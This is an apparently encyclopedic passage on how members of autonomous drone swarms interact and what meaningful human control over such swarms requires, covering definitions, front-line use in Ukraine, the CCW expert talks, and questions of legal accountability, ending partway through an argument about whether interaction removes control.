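# Machine-machine interaction in autonomous swarms and meaningful human control

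## What a swarm is and how its members interact

A robotic swarm is a group of robots that coordinate to pursue a common goal. The robots may fly, drive, float or dive, though in current military use they are mostly small drones. A person gives the group a task, such as searching a valley, and the robots divide the work and adjust to each other as they go. The idea comes from biology. A single ant is almost blind, yet a colony forages over wide ground and kills large prey without any ant directing the others. Since the 1980s, engineers have tried to get similar coordination from fairly simple machines.

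Machine-machine interaction is the exchange of signals, or the mutual reaction, among swarm members that changes what they do without a person approving each change. Human-machine interaction is communication between those members and the people who command or supervise them. The balance between the two has become a diplomatic question in the discussions of autonomous weapons that governments have held since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Some people argue that once armed robots make decisions among themselves, nobody can keep meaningful human control. This contested standard requires that people, not machines, in substance determine the use of force and answer for it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) examined the argument in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) that drew on 21 interviews and a focus group of 15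 specialists. They concluded that the argument may hold in some circumstances, but that swarming does not in itself rule out meaningful human control.

### Swarms and groups that resemble them

There is no generally agreed definition of a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli propose a working definition in which several robots "coordinate their actions to work collectively" towards a goal. Size matters little to this definition, and the experts they cite disagree about the minimum, with some accepting two robots as a swarm and others requiring at least 40. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) defines a swarm by its internal communication and coordination, and considers an attack with many weapons but no such coordination to be at most a "proto-swarm".

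Much of what the press calls a swarm fails on this point. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones at Ukraine in a single raid, but Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) classes these raids as salvos, because each drone generally flies a route that planners set beforehand. No public evidence shows the Shaheds dividing up targets in flight or regrouping after losses. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with 117 drones positioned deep inside Russia, was not a swarm either, because its coordination came from eighteen months of human planning. The Lowy Institute had earlier concluded that multi-drone attacks on a Russian airbase and Saudi oil fields were not swarms.

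Light shows are the other familiar case. Intel flew 1,218 drones for the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, and an external computer controlled them all. When several pilots each fly their own drone, the pilots may coordinate very well over the radio, but each drone does only what its own pilot tells it.

A rough way to distinguish a swarm from other groups of drones is by what happens when one drone drops out partway through a task. In a swarm, other members take over its share of the work without a person having to tell them to. In a salvo, the rest fly on, and in a light show, the picture is left with a gap. If each drone has its own pilot, one pilot may call for help and another may steer a drone over.

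Drones that swerve to avoid collisions are hard to classify under this test. They react to one another, which is a limited form of machine-machine interaction, but swerving alone is not collaboration. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli acknowledge that some light-show drones may have this limited awareness of their neighbours. They add that an observer who does not know the algorithms can have trouble telling a swarm from a large group of drones that do not cooperate.

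Specialists also disagree about whether a group with a central controller is a swarm. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, a swarm developer, complains in a white paper that most investment in "swarm robots" goes to warehouse systems in which one computer coordinates everything. TII (2026) does not count these as swarms, although it accepts that a practical swarm may need some central control. Verbruggen reports that many roboticists are just as strict, but she includes centralised groups because policy discussions usually do. The wider usage is better for questions of human control, because a robot that takes its task from a leader robot is still acting on an instruction that no person approved.

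*Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a borderline case of a swarm now in use at the Ukrainian front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. They fly there without GPS. The operator can switch between drones with a click and takes manual control in the final minutes. The ministry describes no negotiation among the drones, so this may be a well-planned convoy more than a swarm. Still, a battalion that uses the system to carry cargo doubled its deliveries within a month, which shows how much one operator can gain without such negotiation.

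### What passes between members

Members of a swarm need to know where the others are, at least to keep their distance or hold a formation. They also share what their sensors detect, such as a blocked road or a patch of heat behind a wall. And they exchange task claims, which tell the others, for example, that one drone is taking the northern sector and they can leave it alone. These claims change with conditions. In *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, Cherevko (2025) relays an account from Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company, of drones that work out the order of an attack and adapt when one of them runs low on battery.

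In explicit communication, one robot sends a message to another over radio, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or infrared light. This works well in a laboratory, but in war an enemy can jam the signal or feed false data into it.

Swarm members can communicate implicitly, without sending messages. A fish in a school turns because the fish beside it has turned, and a drone with a camera can do the same. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also count shared expectations as implicit communication, such as when players in a sports team know roughly where their team-mates will run because they have all learned the same play. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, adds a method used by termites, which biologists call stigmergy. One termite alters its surroundings, and the next responds to the change.

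In TII's flocking rule, for example, each robot adjusts its motion to the robots around it, and a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function of distance, sets how much each neighbour counts. In its standard form the weight is w = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the neighbour and σ is a range that the designer chooses. A neighbour at distance σ has a weight of about 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at twice that distance and 0.01 at three times. Because the weight fades smoothly, a formation can split around an obstacle without being ordered to and merge again behind it, with no abrupt switch from one mode to another.

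Scharre points out that swarms whose members coordinate by watching each other are immune to direct jamming of their communications, since there is no signal to jam. Smoke or darkness might still disrupt their coordination. Because drones can coordinate by sight, radio silence is poor evidence that they are acting independently. It is also harder for an investigator to find out afterwards why such a swarm turned left, because the drones sent no messages about the turn.

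### A search mission from order to finish

The mission below combines TII's flood-response examples with a search task that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe. The drones are all unarmed.

| Step | What happens | Kind of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A civil-defence officer marks a flooded district on a map and orders a search for stranded people. | Human-machine |
| 2 | The drones divide the district into sectors and each takes one. | Machine-machine |
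| 3 | They search, update one another on the ground they have covered, and keep their distance. | Machine-machine |
| 4 | Two drones lose contact with the command post, and their neighbours relay their reports. | Machine-machine |
| 5 | One drone detects what may be a person on a roof. The nearest drones come to confirm, and the others widen their sectors to fill the gap. | Machine-machine |
| 6 | The alert and the pictures reach the officer, who decides that it is a person and sends a boat. | Human-machine |
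| 7 | The officer ends the search and the drones fly home. | Human-machine |

The officer acts in three of the seven steps, deciding why and where to search, what the drones' findings mean, and when to stop. Between those steps, the drones redraw their own sectors, possibly without the officer noticing, which seems harmless in a flood search.

TII describes a supervisory software agent that filters the alerts for the officer and can suggest or even authorise new tasks for nearby robots. With such an agent, the officer in step 6 sees only what a machine has selected. If the drones carried explosives, steps 2 to 4 could stay the same. Human control would depend on whether the drones that converge in step 5 are allowed to attack, and on whether the officer looks at the pictures before they do.

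Ekelhof and Persi Paoli sort the ways of shaping a swarm's behaviour into three layers. Command is what people order, as the officer does in steps 1 and 7. Control, which has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use, is how the order is distributed. A control architecture determines how a human command reaches the members and who assigns the tasks. For instance, the officer's order might go to a single drone that divides up the work, or to all of them at once. Coordination is how the members carry out the tasks, using a cooperation method such as an auction in which drones bid for sectors. The study describes four architectures and four methods, and one swarm may mix several. Designers choose the architecture and the method largely before launch, so people have shaped the machine-machine steps even if no one takes part in them during the operation.

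### Why armed forces want interaction

The most obvious reason to link drones into a swarm is staffing. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite a figure that keeping one Predator, a large remotely piloted aircraft, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. Small drones need far fewer, but SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* notes that each would still need its own pilot without software to link them. The US research agency DARPA wanted one pilot to steer 250 drones through a mock city in its OFFSET programme, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. No pilot could fly 250 aircraft individually, so at that scale the drones have to handle spacing, routes and the division of work themselves.

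A second attraction is speed, because a drone that reacts to what is in front of it does not have to wait for an instruction from a distant headquarters. But a decentralised swarm's overall plan may be worse. Scharre observes that a fully decentralised swarm may need several rounds of adjustment to arrive at the best solution, while a central planner can reach a good-enough one sooner if the radio links can carry the data.

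Interaction also helps a swarm to survive. If one member crashes, another can take its place. Decentralised swarms need less bandwidth and have no single point of failure, so jamming the link to headquarters may not stop them. Armed forces value this resilience highly, but it can also make a swarm harder to control. A swarm that can carry on when an enemy cuts the link to its operator can also carry on when the operator urgently wants to call it back, unless its designers have provided for that case. According to Verbruggen, the swarms that best resist disruption are also harder to predict.

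Low cost is an uncertain advantage of swarms. Verbruggen expects units cheap enough for armies to field large numbers again. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli are less sure of the saving, because drones that must navigate, identify targets and communicate with one another at the same time can be quite expensive.

### Autonomous weapons and the human "loop"

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition, but most discussion starts from something close to this one. Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks on its own, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody supervises the attack once the weapon is active. Usage varies. For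 example, TII applies "man-in-the-loop" to a person who supervises the robots without controlling every action, which others would call on the loop.

Neither the definition nor the phrases refer to a group. A single missile that hunts for radars by itself is an autonomous weapon but not a swarm. Many swarms are not weapons. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a demonstration in which ten quadcopters flew over snowy forest and relayed video to operators on the ground. Verbruggen warns against treating such swarms as irrelevant to the use of force, since the information they gather can lead to a deadly strike by another weapon.

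A person can also make every targeting decision for an armed swarm. In an example from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, a human operator chooses the target and authorises the attack, and the swarm works out which member should carry it out, based on distance and payload. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe Ukrainian practice similarly. Linked drones share information and divide tasks, while the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. Fink and Westlake write from inside the industry and show the practice at its best. A demonstration by the drone-software company Auterion left even more to the operator. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, describes the operator picking five separate spots on the camera image of an old tank and pressing one button. Five drones carrying chalk instead of explosives then fly the last 200 metres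 on their own, each locked onto its own spot.

### From prototypes to the front

In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units were using Swarmer's drone-swarm software against Russian positions. Analysts regard this as the first consistent use of swarm technology in combat, according to The Decoder. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, one officer says that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. Other units had flown as many as eight together, and the company had tested 25. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli had found no operational military swarm in 2020 and called the technology "rather brittle". Verbruggen, writing a few months before them, thought that such swarms were still a few decades away.

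The numbers have grown since. Fink and Westlake report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, though not all of these necessarily involved a swarm. As of August 2026, Militarnyi judged that neither Ukraine nor Russia had yet achieved autonomous coordination at scale. The swarms now in combat are small groups on local missions, while the diplomatic debate is mostly about hundreds of cooperating machines.

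## What meaningful human control requires of a group of machines

Most accounts of meaningful human control describe one person and one weapon. A swarm is harder to judge, because each drone may meet a requirement that the group as a whole fails.

### Where the phrase comes from

According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the British campaign organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. The organisation reasoned from two cases that it thought most people would agree were unacceptable. In the first, a machine applies force with no human control. In the second, an operator presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to, without knowing what they are firing at. The word "meaningful" is there to exclude the second case, in which the operator's control is only nominal.

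In 2016 Article 36 set out its requirements for meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user should have accurate information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings. People should have time to judge and to step in. Somebody should be accountable afterwards.

Governments and alliances have since settled on different phrases. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, lists "appropriate human oversight" for the United Kingdom, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO, and "meaningful human control" for 42 states that made a joint statement in September 2025. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" too vague for practical use and proposes "mindful" instead. A new adjective would probably change little, since states also disagree about what people must actually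 be able to do. Article 36 seems relaxed about the label. Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, records the organisation describing such phrases as an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific rules to give it substance. (The GGE is the Group of Governmental Experts that discusses the subject under the CCW, and LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

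### Two conditions from philosophy

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, worked out the best-known theory of the concept in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They propose two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons.
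- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for the outcome.

Neither condition requires anyone to steer the machine. Suppose a commander would call off a strike if a school bus drove up. A missile that turns away when the bus appears tracks that reason even if nobody is watching, whereas a remotely piloted drone fails to track it if the exhausted pilot overlooks the bus.

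Tracking has to be checked for the swarm as a whole, not only for each drone. Suppose ten drones with small warheads are each programmed to attack only if their own blast will leave a neighbouring house standing. Every drone obeys its rule, but the combined blasts bring the house down. The commander's reason was to spare the house, and the group did not respond to it. A designer can fix this by making the drones add up their expected damage before they strike. In this case, more machine-machine interaction would improve human control.

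Tracing has a different weakness, which is that knowledge of the swarm may be divided among several people. One company may write the coordination software and another the target recognition software, while the officer who gives the order knows the terrain well but neither program. Tracing requires at least one person who understands enough of the whole, so an armed force that buys its swarm in pieces has to train such a person deliberately.

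### Control before the launch

Merel Ekelhof, who later co-wrote the UNIDIR study, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the search for one decisive moment of control misunderstands how armed forces work. NATO's process for planned strikes has six phases. Commanders set goals, staff develop targets, specialists match weapons to them, a commander decides and assigns forces, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Legal advisers and intelligence officers contribute along the way. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see what it hits, yet few people conclude that the bomb was out of human control. On this view, the organisation exercises control, and the person closest to the weapon may have only a small share of it.

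This account suits swarms well, since much of what a swarm does depends on choices people make before it takes off. Several governments reason similarly. At the consultation that Varella summarised, Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before a weapon selects its target. France emphasised the limits people set on a mission's time, space and objectives, but thought some situations would require more direct control during use.

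Human Rights Watch objected at the same meeting that control is meaningful only "at the time of attack, not long before". Its example was proportionality, the rule that an attack must not cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. Somebody has to weigh the two in the conditions of the moment, which change. The objection is stronger for swarms than for the pilot's bomb. The planners of the bombing run knew the exact building, so they could estimate how many people lived next to it. When planners give a swarm only a category, such as "artillery", they have no particular place to examine. Ekelhof's account therefore supports human control of a swarm only to the extent that the earlier phases produced knowledge about the targets the swarm will find.

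### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the Australian researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose dropping the word "control". They take meaningful human control to mean that an operator directly supervises a system and can step in. They find it paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then confine it in this way, and they add that an enemy can disrupt the link on which supervision depends. Their model is mission command, a military doctrine with roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the limits, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and the subordinate, in this case a machine, works out how to achieve it.

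Mission command is clearly attractive for large swarms, but it relies on qualities of the subordinate. A lieutenant understands why an objective matters, can refuse an unlawful order and can be court-martialled. Hepworth and colleagues compare the doctrine's principles with what machines can do, and they mark mutual trust as inapplicable. Shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative each receive a "Yes and No". They apply only a few principles, such as competence and risk acceptance, to machines without reservation. Before launch, the commander of a swarm would have to write into its limits much of what a lieutenant decides by judgement. Mission command would then differ mostly in vocabulary from the control that Germany and France described.

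Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had already used the term for something more concrete. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, similar to the advance care directives in which patients set out what doctors may do to them once they can no longer decide. Responsible people would decide beforehand, without time pressure, which actions a system may take in which circumstances. For swarms, Devitt suggests breaking down the group's decision-making before operations. Testers would run the swarm at full speed in simulation against numerous risks, and people would study the varied results and write guidance from them. This is a practical way for people to govern machines that act faster than people can think, but it covers only the situations that somebody thought to simulate. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for law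 and ethics.

### The wording that states agreed

The GGE worked for over two years from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. In its version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons within international law, particularly international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The text does not contain the word "meaningful".

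States distinguish "judgement" from "control". South Africa explained in 2025 that control concerns operating the weapon and overseeing it throughout targeting, while judgement is the higher-level decision about when, how and under what conditions to use it. A commander can exercise judgement about a whole swarm at once, but control in South Africa's sense has to extend to the machines that strike.

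The December text then lists measures by which states "should ensure" this judgement and control. Five of them bear directly on swarms:

- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously.
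- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- Operators can deactivate it in time "and/or" it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The "and/or" in the fourth measure means that a swarm nobody can recall would still comply if its drones shut themselves down after twenty minutes.

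A separate paragraph of the draft prohibits the use of such weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in attack, as IHL requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards this as essential. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the provision, along with requirements that the weapons work predictably, reliably, traceably and explainably. It also asked them to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. In the 2025 consultation, the ICRC explained that people need to keep control over a weapon's effects but do not need direct physical control of it at all times.

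The experts adopted their final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. It is officially dated 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), although the delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and certain other states had insisted on changes, and the text lost its references to design and development, its ethical considerations, and its passage on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of that passage is serious for swarms, because investigators cannot reconstruct a decision spread over many machines unless the machines are designed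 to keep a record of it.

The adjective "context-appropriate" seems to have gone as well. In den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment" without it when he presented the report a week later, in a meeting transcribed as United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey's delegate had used the same words on the last day of the experts' session. Paragraph numbers also changed, as the chair pointed out when he introduced a revised draft in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so paragraph references in commentary on the July draft do not match later versions. On the last day of the session, the definition was in paragraph 25 and the rule on mission parameters was in paragraph 36(d).

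### Objections from Turkey, Russia and the United States

Turkey joined the consensus on conditions that its delegate read into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. In Turkey's view, the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understands paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. That reading would probably cover most of what members of a swarm decide among themselves, such as spacing and routes. It less clearly covers a case in which the group loses a drone and the others widen their search beyond the area that the officer marked.

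The United States objects mainly on legal grounds. In May 2025 it said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL. It argued that states interpret the term differently and that combining judgment and control in one phrase would only add to the confusion. In its view, control is one way among others to obey the law, and the experts should spell out existing duties and specific measures to fulfil them. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that at the March 2026 session, American representatives again declined to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. Australia accepted the term as a compromise but agreed that human control is not a separate legal duty.

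Russia called the term subjective and unrelated to international law, but it accepts that human control matters. Its delegates listed several ways to exercise that control: limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as timely intervention and deactivation. Russia's condition is that each state chooses its own forms and methods, which would let it endorse nearly every measure in the December text without being bound by any of them.

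The camps disagree less on substance than their dispute over wording suggests. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany also said in 2025 that direct control is not always necessary. Much of the remaining disagreement is over who decides how much control is enough.

### What the November 2026 conference decided

On 21 November 2026, the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva gave the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. States postponed deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, the legal news site Jurist reports.

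*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank during the last night. A clear majority had earlier backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the proposal on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any state can still block a binding result. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward".

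### One weapon or many?

Neither the December 2025 rolling text nor the ICRC's August 2026 paper mentions swarms or weapons that interact with one another. The closest wording is the rolling text's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other technology. To qualify, the combination must be able to identify, select and attack a target without an operator taking part in any of these tasks.

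The phrase "one or more weapons" allows a swarm to be treated as a single system, which closes a loophole. Suppose an unarmed scout drone identifies a vehicle, a second drone selects it from several candidates and a third crashes into it. No drone has performed all three tasks, so lawyers who examined each one separately might find no autonomous weapon, even though the group has found and destroyed a target without human help.

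The choice also changes the effect of the limits. A cap on the number of engagements does not constrain a drone that destroys itself in its first attack, but the same cap could limit a swarm of a hundred such drones to five strikes. The text does not specify whether the cap applies to each drone or to the whole swarm. It also does not define "functionally integrated", and two swarms from different manufacturers that react to each other by sight would be hard to classify.

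In den Bosch's explanation of paragraph 25 in September 2026 helps clarify how specific a human choice has to be. He told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If the personnel planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a particular group of targets, such as one formation they have identified, this counts as a human choice of target. If they determine only a category and the system chooses objects within it, the system still falls within the definition. Another delegation explained the underlying principle in a United Nations transcript, saying that the essential question is who determines the target, and that exactly when a machine carries out that choice matters less.

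### Four tests and what they apply to

Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on Ekelhof and Eklund, list four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a means to intervene and enough time to use it. Designers have to build and test the system so that it behaves predictably and reliably. An accountability framework has to cover the system's whole life. The ICRC and the rolling text add limits on a weapon's effects, which this list does not treat separately.

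These demands reduce to whether people can anticipate any weapon's effects, limit them, intervene in time, and answer for the result. This four-part grouping is this reference's own, and no treaty or government has adopted it. Training and testing are not listed separately because they are ways to help people anticipate a weapon's effects.

| Test | Main basis | Where it has to hold in a swarm |
|---|---|---|
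| Anticipate | GGE on LAWS and ICRC: no use if people cannot anticipate the effects | The whole group, and every attack it may make |
| Limit | GGE on LAWS: target types, duration, area, number of engagements | Area and time for every member, number of strikes for the group |
| Intervene | Hepworth and colleagues: a means to step in, with time to understand and decide | Every attack while there is still time, and the group as a whole |
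| Answer for | GGE on LAWS: responsibility cannot pass to machines | Every attack |

To *anticipate* a swarm's effects, an officer needs to know what the group might hit and how badly that could go wrong, but not which drone will fly where. Testing drones one at a time will not reveal those group risks. Suppose a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1% of its attacks, and fifty drones attack once each. If their errors are independent, the expected number of mistaken strikes is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If instead one drone classifies the target and the other forty-nine act on its classification, the expected number is still 0.5, but there is a 99% chance of no mistaken strike and a 1% chance of fifty. The single-drone error rate is the same in both swarms, so an officer who knew only that rate could not tell which of these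 risks the swarm posed.

The law of armed conflict also requires judgments about each attack, but it is not always clear where one attack by a swarm ends and the next begins. Several states, including the United Kingdom, have declared that they judge military advantage by the attack as a whole, which could allow a commander to assess fifty coordinated strikes together. But Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on targeting, forbids bombarding a town as if clearly separate military objectives in it were one. A commander who approves "the eastern district" as a target and releases a swarm over it may be breaking this rule.

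Some limits work best when built into each drone. If every drone has the same boundary and shutdown time, and its navigation works, the group cannot leave the area or keep operating after the mission ends. A limit on the group's total strikes is harder to enforce. To stop at five, the drones must share their counts, and jamming can make the total wrong. A cruder solution is to arm only five of them.

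To *intervene*, an operator has to cancel the task for the whole group as well as stop the individual drone. When an ordinary missile aborts, it does not pass its target to another missile. A drone in a swarm may do so, and its neighbour might then complete the attack that the operator called off. The command therefore has to withdraw the target from every drone before any of them strikes. Human Rights Watch pointed out that a kill switch is only as meaningful as the time the operator has to use it. If a group jointly selects a target and strikes within two seconds, the operator effectively has no kill switch.

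*Answering for* the result requires that, for each strike, somebody can give reasons for the decision that allowed it and investigators can identify that decision. Each drone does not need its own responsible person, and the same officer may answer for fifty strikes if that officer knew enough about all of them.

### An area, a target type and ten drones

An officer approves up to four strikes on armoured vehicles within a rectangle of two by three kilometres over thirty minutes. Ten drones take off, some with small warheads and some with large ones. One detects a tank beside a barn. The drones compare their distance to the tank, battery charge and payload, and a different drone attacks.

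The swarm chose this tank from among the armoured vehicles in the rectangle, and it chose which drone would strike. The choice of drone resembles a battery commander's decision about which gun to assign. Often it won't matter to anyone, but it does if the selected drone carries a large warhead and there are people in the barn. Instead of approving each assignment, an officer can plan as if the most destructive drone will always be the one to strike. If that drone's strike would destroy the barn, the officer should exclude the large warheads or the area around the barn.

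The choice of vehicle is more serious. The drones might choose an armoured ambulance, which the law protects, or a tank whose crew is climbing out with their hands raised. The officer approved armoured vehicles as a type and did not specifically approve an attack in either case. That approval may still be informed enough on an empty plain that scouts have watched for hours, because the officer has good reason to think that any armoured vehicle there is an enemy tank in use. It would not be informed enough on a road with refugees, however well the drones cooperate.

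If the officer had instead marked this tank on a screen and let the swarm choose only the drone, the chair's explanation of paragraph 25 suggests that the system would not count as a lethal autonomous weapon in that use. The drones could exchange identical messages in both cases, which is relevant to the claim that interaction by itself rules out control.

In the original case, the limits hold as long as the drones can keep a shared count up to four. The officer can intervene only if they see the tank before the strike and can withdraw it as a target from all ten drones. Otherwise, the officer's last real decision was to approve the rectangle, and the officer must answer for that decision.

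### Who answers for a decision spread over many machines

States agree that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines," as the rolling text puts it, and that they must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command. They disagree about whether existing law achieves this. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) maintains that responsibility requires meaningful human control over the weapon. Hepworth and colleagues reply in effect that the worry is misplaced, because people always make the decisions that lead up to deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility.

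León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that humanitarian law treats each attack as the product of a discrete decision, whereas networked weapons' decisions arise from interaction among sensors and platforms. International criminal law requires human intent tied to a specific attack. If a commander launches a swarm behind enemy lines, jamming cuts the link and the drones cause deaths that nobody foresaw, there may be no one with the required intent. Verification is also difficult because nobody can establish what the drones detected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites reported deaths from autonomous drones in Ukraine, in a swarm strike in 2024 and a Russian strike in July 2026, as signs that the problem is no longer theoretical.

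Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls drone swarms "decentralized by definition", but some have a leader or a central controller, and an investigator may be able to trace the decision to that leader or controller. The difficulty with intent would also arise without decentralisation, as with a single jammed drone that chooses its own target.

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He argued that someone can be responsible for a particular engagement even if nobody controls it. The person who decides to use the weapon must take feasible precautions and must not release a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants where both are present. Anyone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them, and so is a superior who knew or should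 have known. A court judging a swarm attack could therefore examine what the officer knew when launching the group, without having to determine which drone "decided" to attack.

Schmitt's reply works better for state responsibility than for individual criminal responsibility. A state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do, including launching a swarm, and the victims' government can demand compensation without proving what anybody intended. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, however, the prosecutor normally has to show intent and knowledge, and an officer who honestly expected the swarm to hit only tanks had no intent to kill the people in the barn. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, which would cover an officer who knew of a serious risk and launched anyway. Command responsibility is also hard to apply,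 because it makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and a drone cannot commit a crime.

Even where the law can hold the officer responsible, Verbruggen asks whether it is fair to blame an operator who could not fully control the swarm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger the "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Devitt's account of moral responsibility suggests a partial answer. On that account, a person is blameworthy only if they had the freedom, knowledge and ability to decide, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. An operator who received forty alerts in a minute and missed one does not meet those conditions.

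But a person can be at fault for the lack of control. An officer who launches a swarm in a crowded town, knowing that nobody can predict what it will do there, has made a free and informed decision to take that risk. Under the rolling text's ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, the officer would have done wrong at take-off, before any drone struck. By this reasoning, the blame falls on the person who accepted the uncertainty, who may more often be a general or a procurement official than the operator.

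The hardest case is the officer who relied in good faith on tests that turned out to be wrong. The officer took precautions, the testers followed their procedure, and the fault lay in how two companies' programs reacted to each other. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticizes the experts' report for assigning no responsibility to the companies that build such systems, and calls for company liability and enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons. Such liability would not require intent, and it could at least secure compensation for the dead person's family, though it would not identify a culprit.

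## The argument that interaction removes human control, and the reply

The claim that nobody can control a swarm usually appears in a sentence or two, with some of the steps left out. The full version below is a reconstruction from remarks by diplomats, engineers and critics, few of whom would sign all of it:

1. What a swarm does depends on interaction among its members.
2. No person directs those interactions.
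3. Nobody can foresee their collective result.
4. People control only what they direct or foresee.

So no one controls what the swarm does.

### Who holds the premises

Almost everyone accepts the first two. Interaction is part of what makes a group of robots a swarm, and many engineers want the robots to interact without a person directing them. Paul Scharre, in an interview published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, described his ideal as a person who "is not really managing or controlling any vehicle individually" while the vehicles divide up the tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli go further and call direct control of each robot in a swarm both impossible and counterproductive. Supporters of swarms thus present the lack of direct control, which critics fear, as an advantage.

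Premise 3 came up at a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva in April 2016. The chair, the German ambassador Michael Biontino, summarised the discussion, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote three paragraphs of his summary. Some participants thought that swarms would make autonomous weapons "inherently unpredictable". According to another paragraph, unpredictability could grow where several systems or swarms interact. The best-known remark is that, with future swarms that multiply an army's strength, "it would be unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained".

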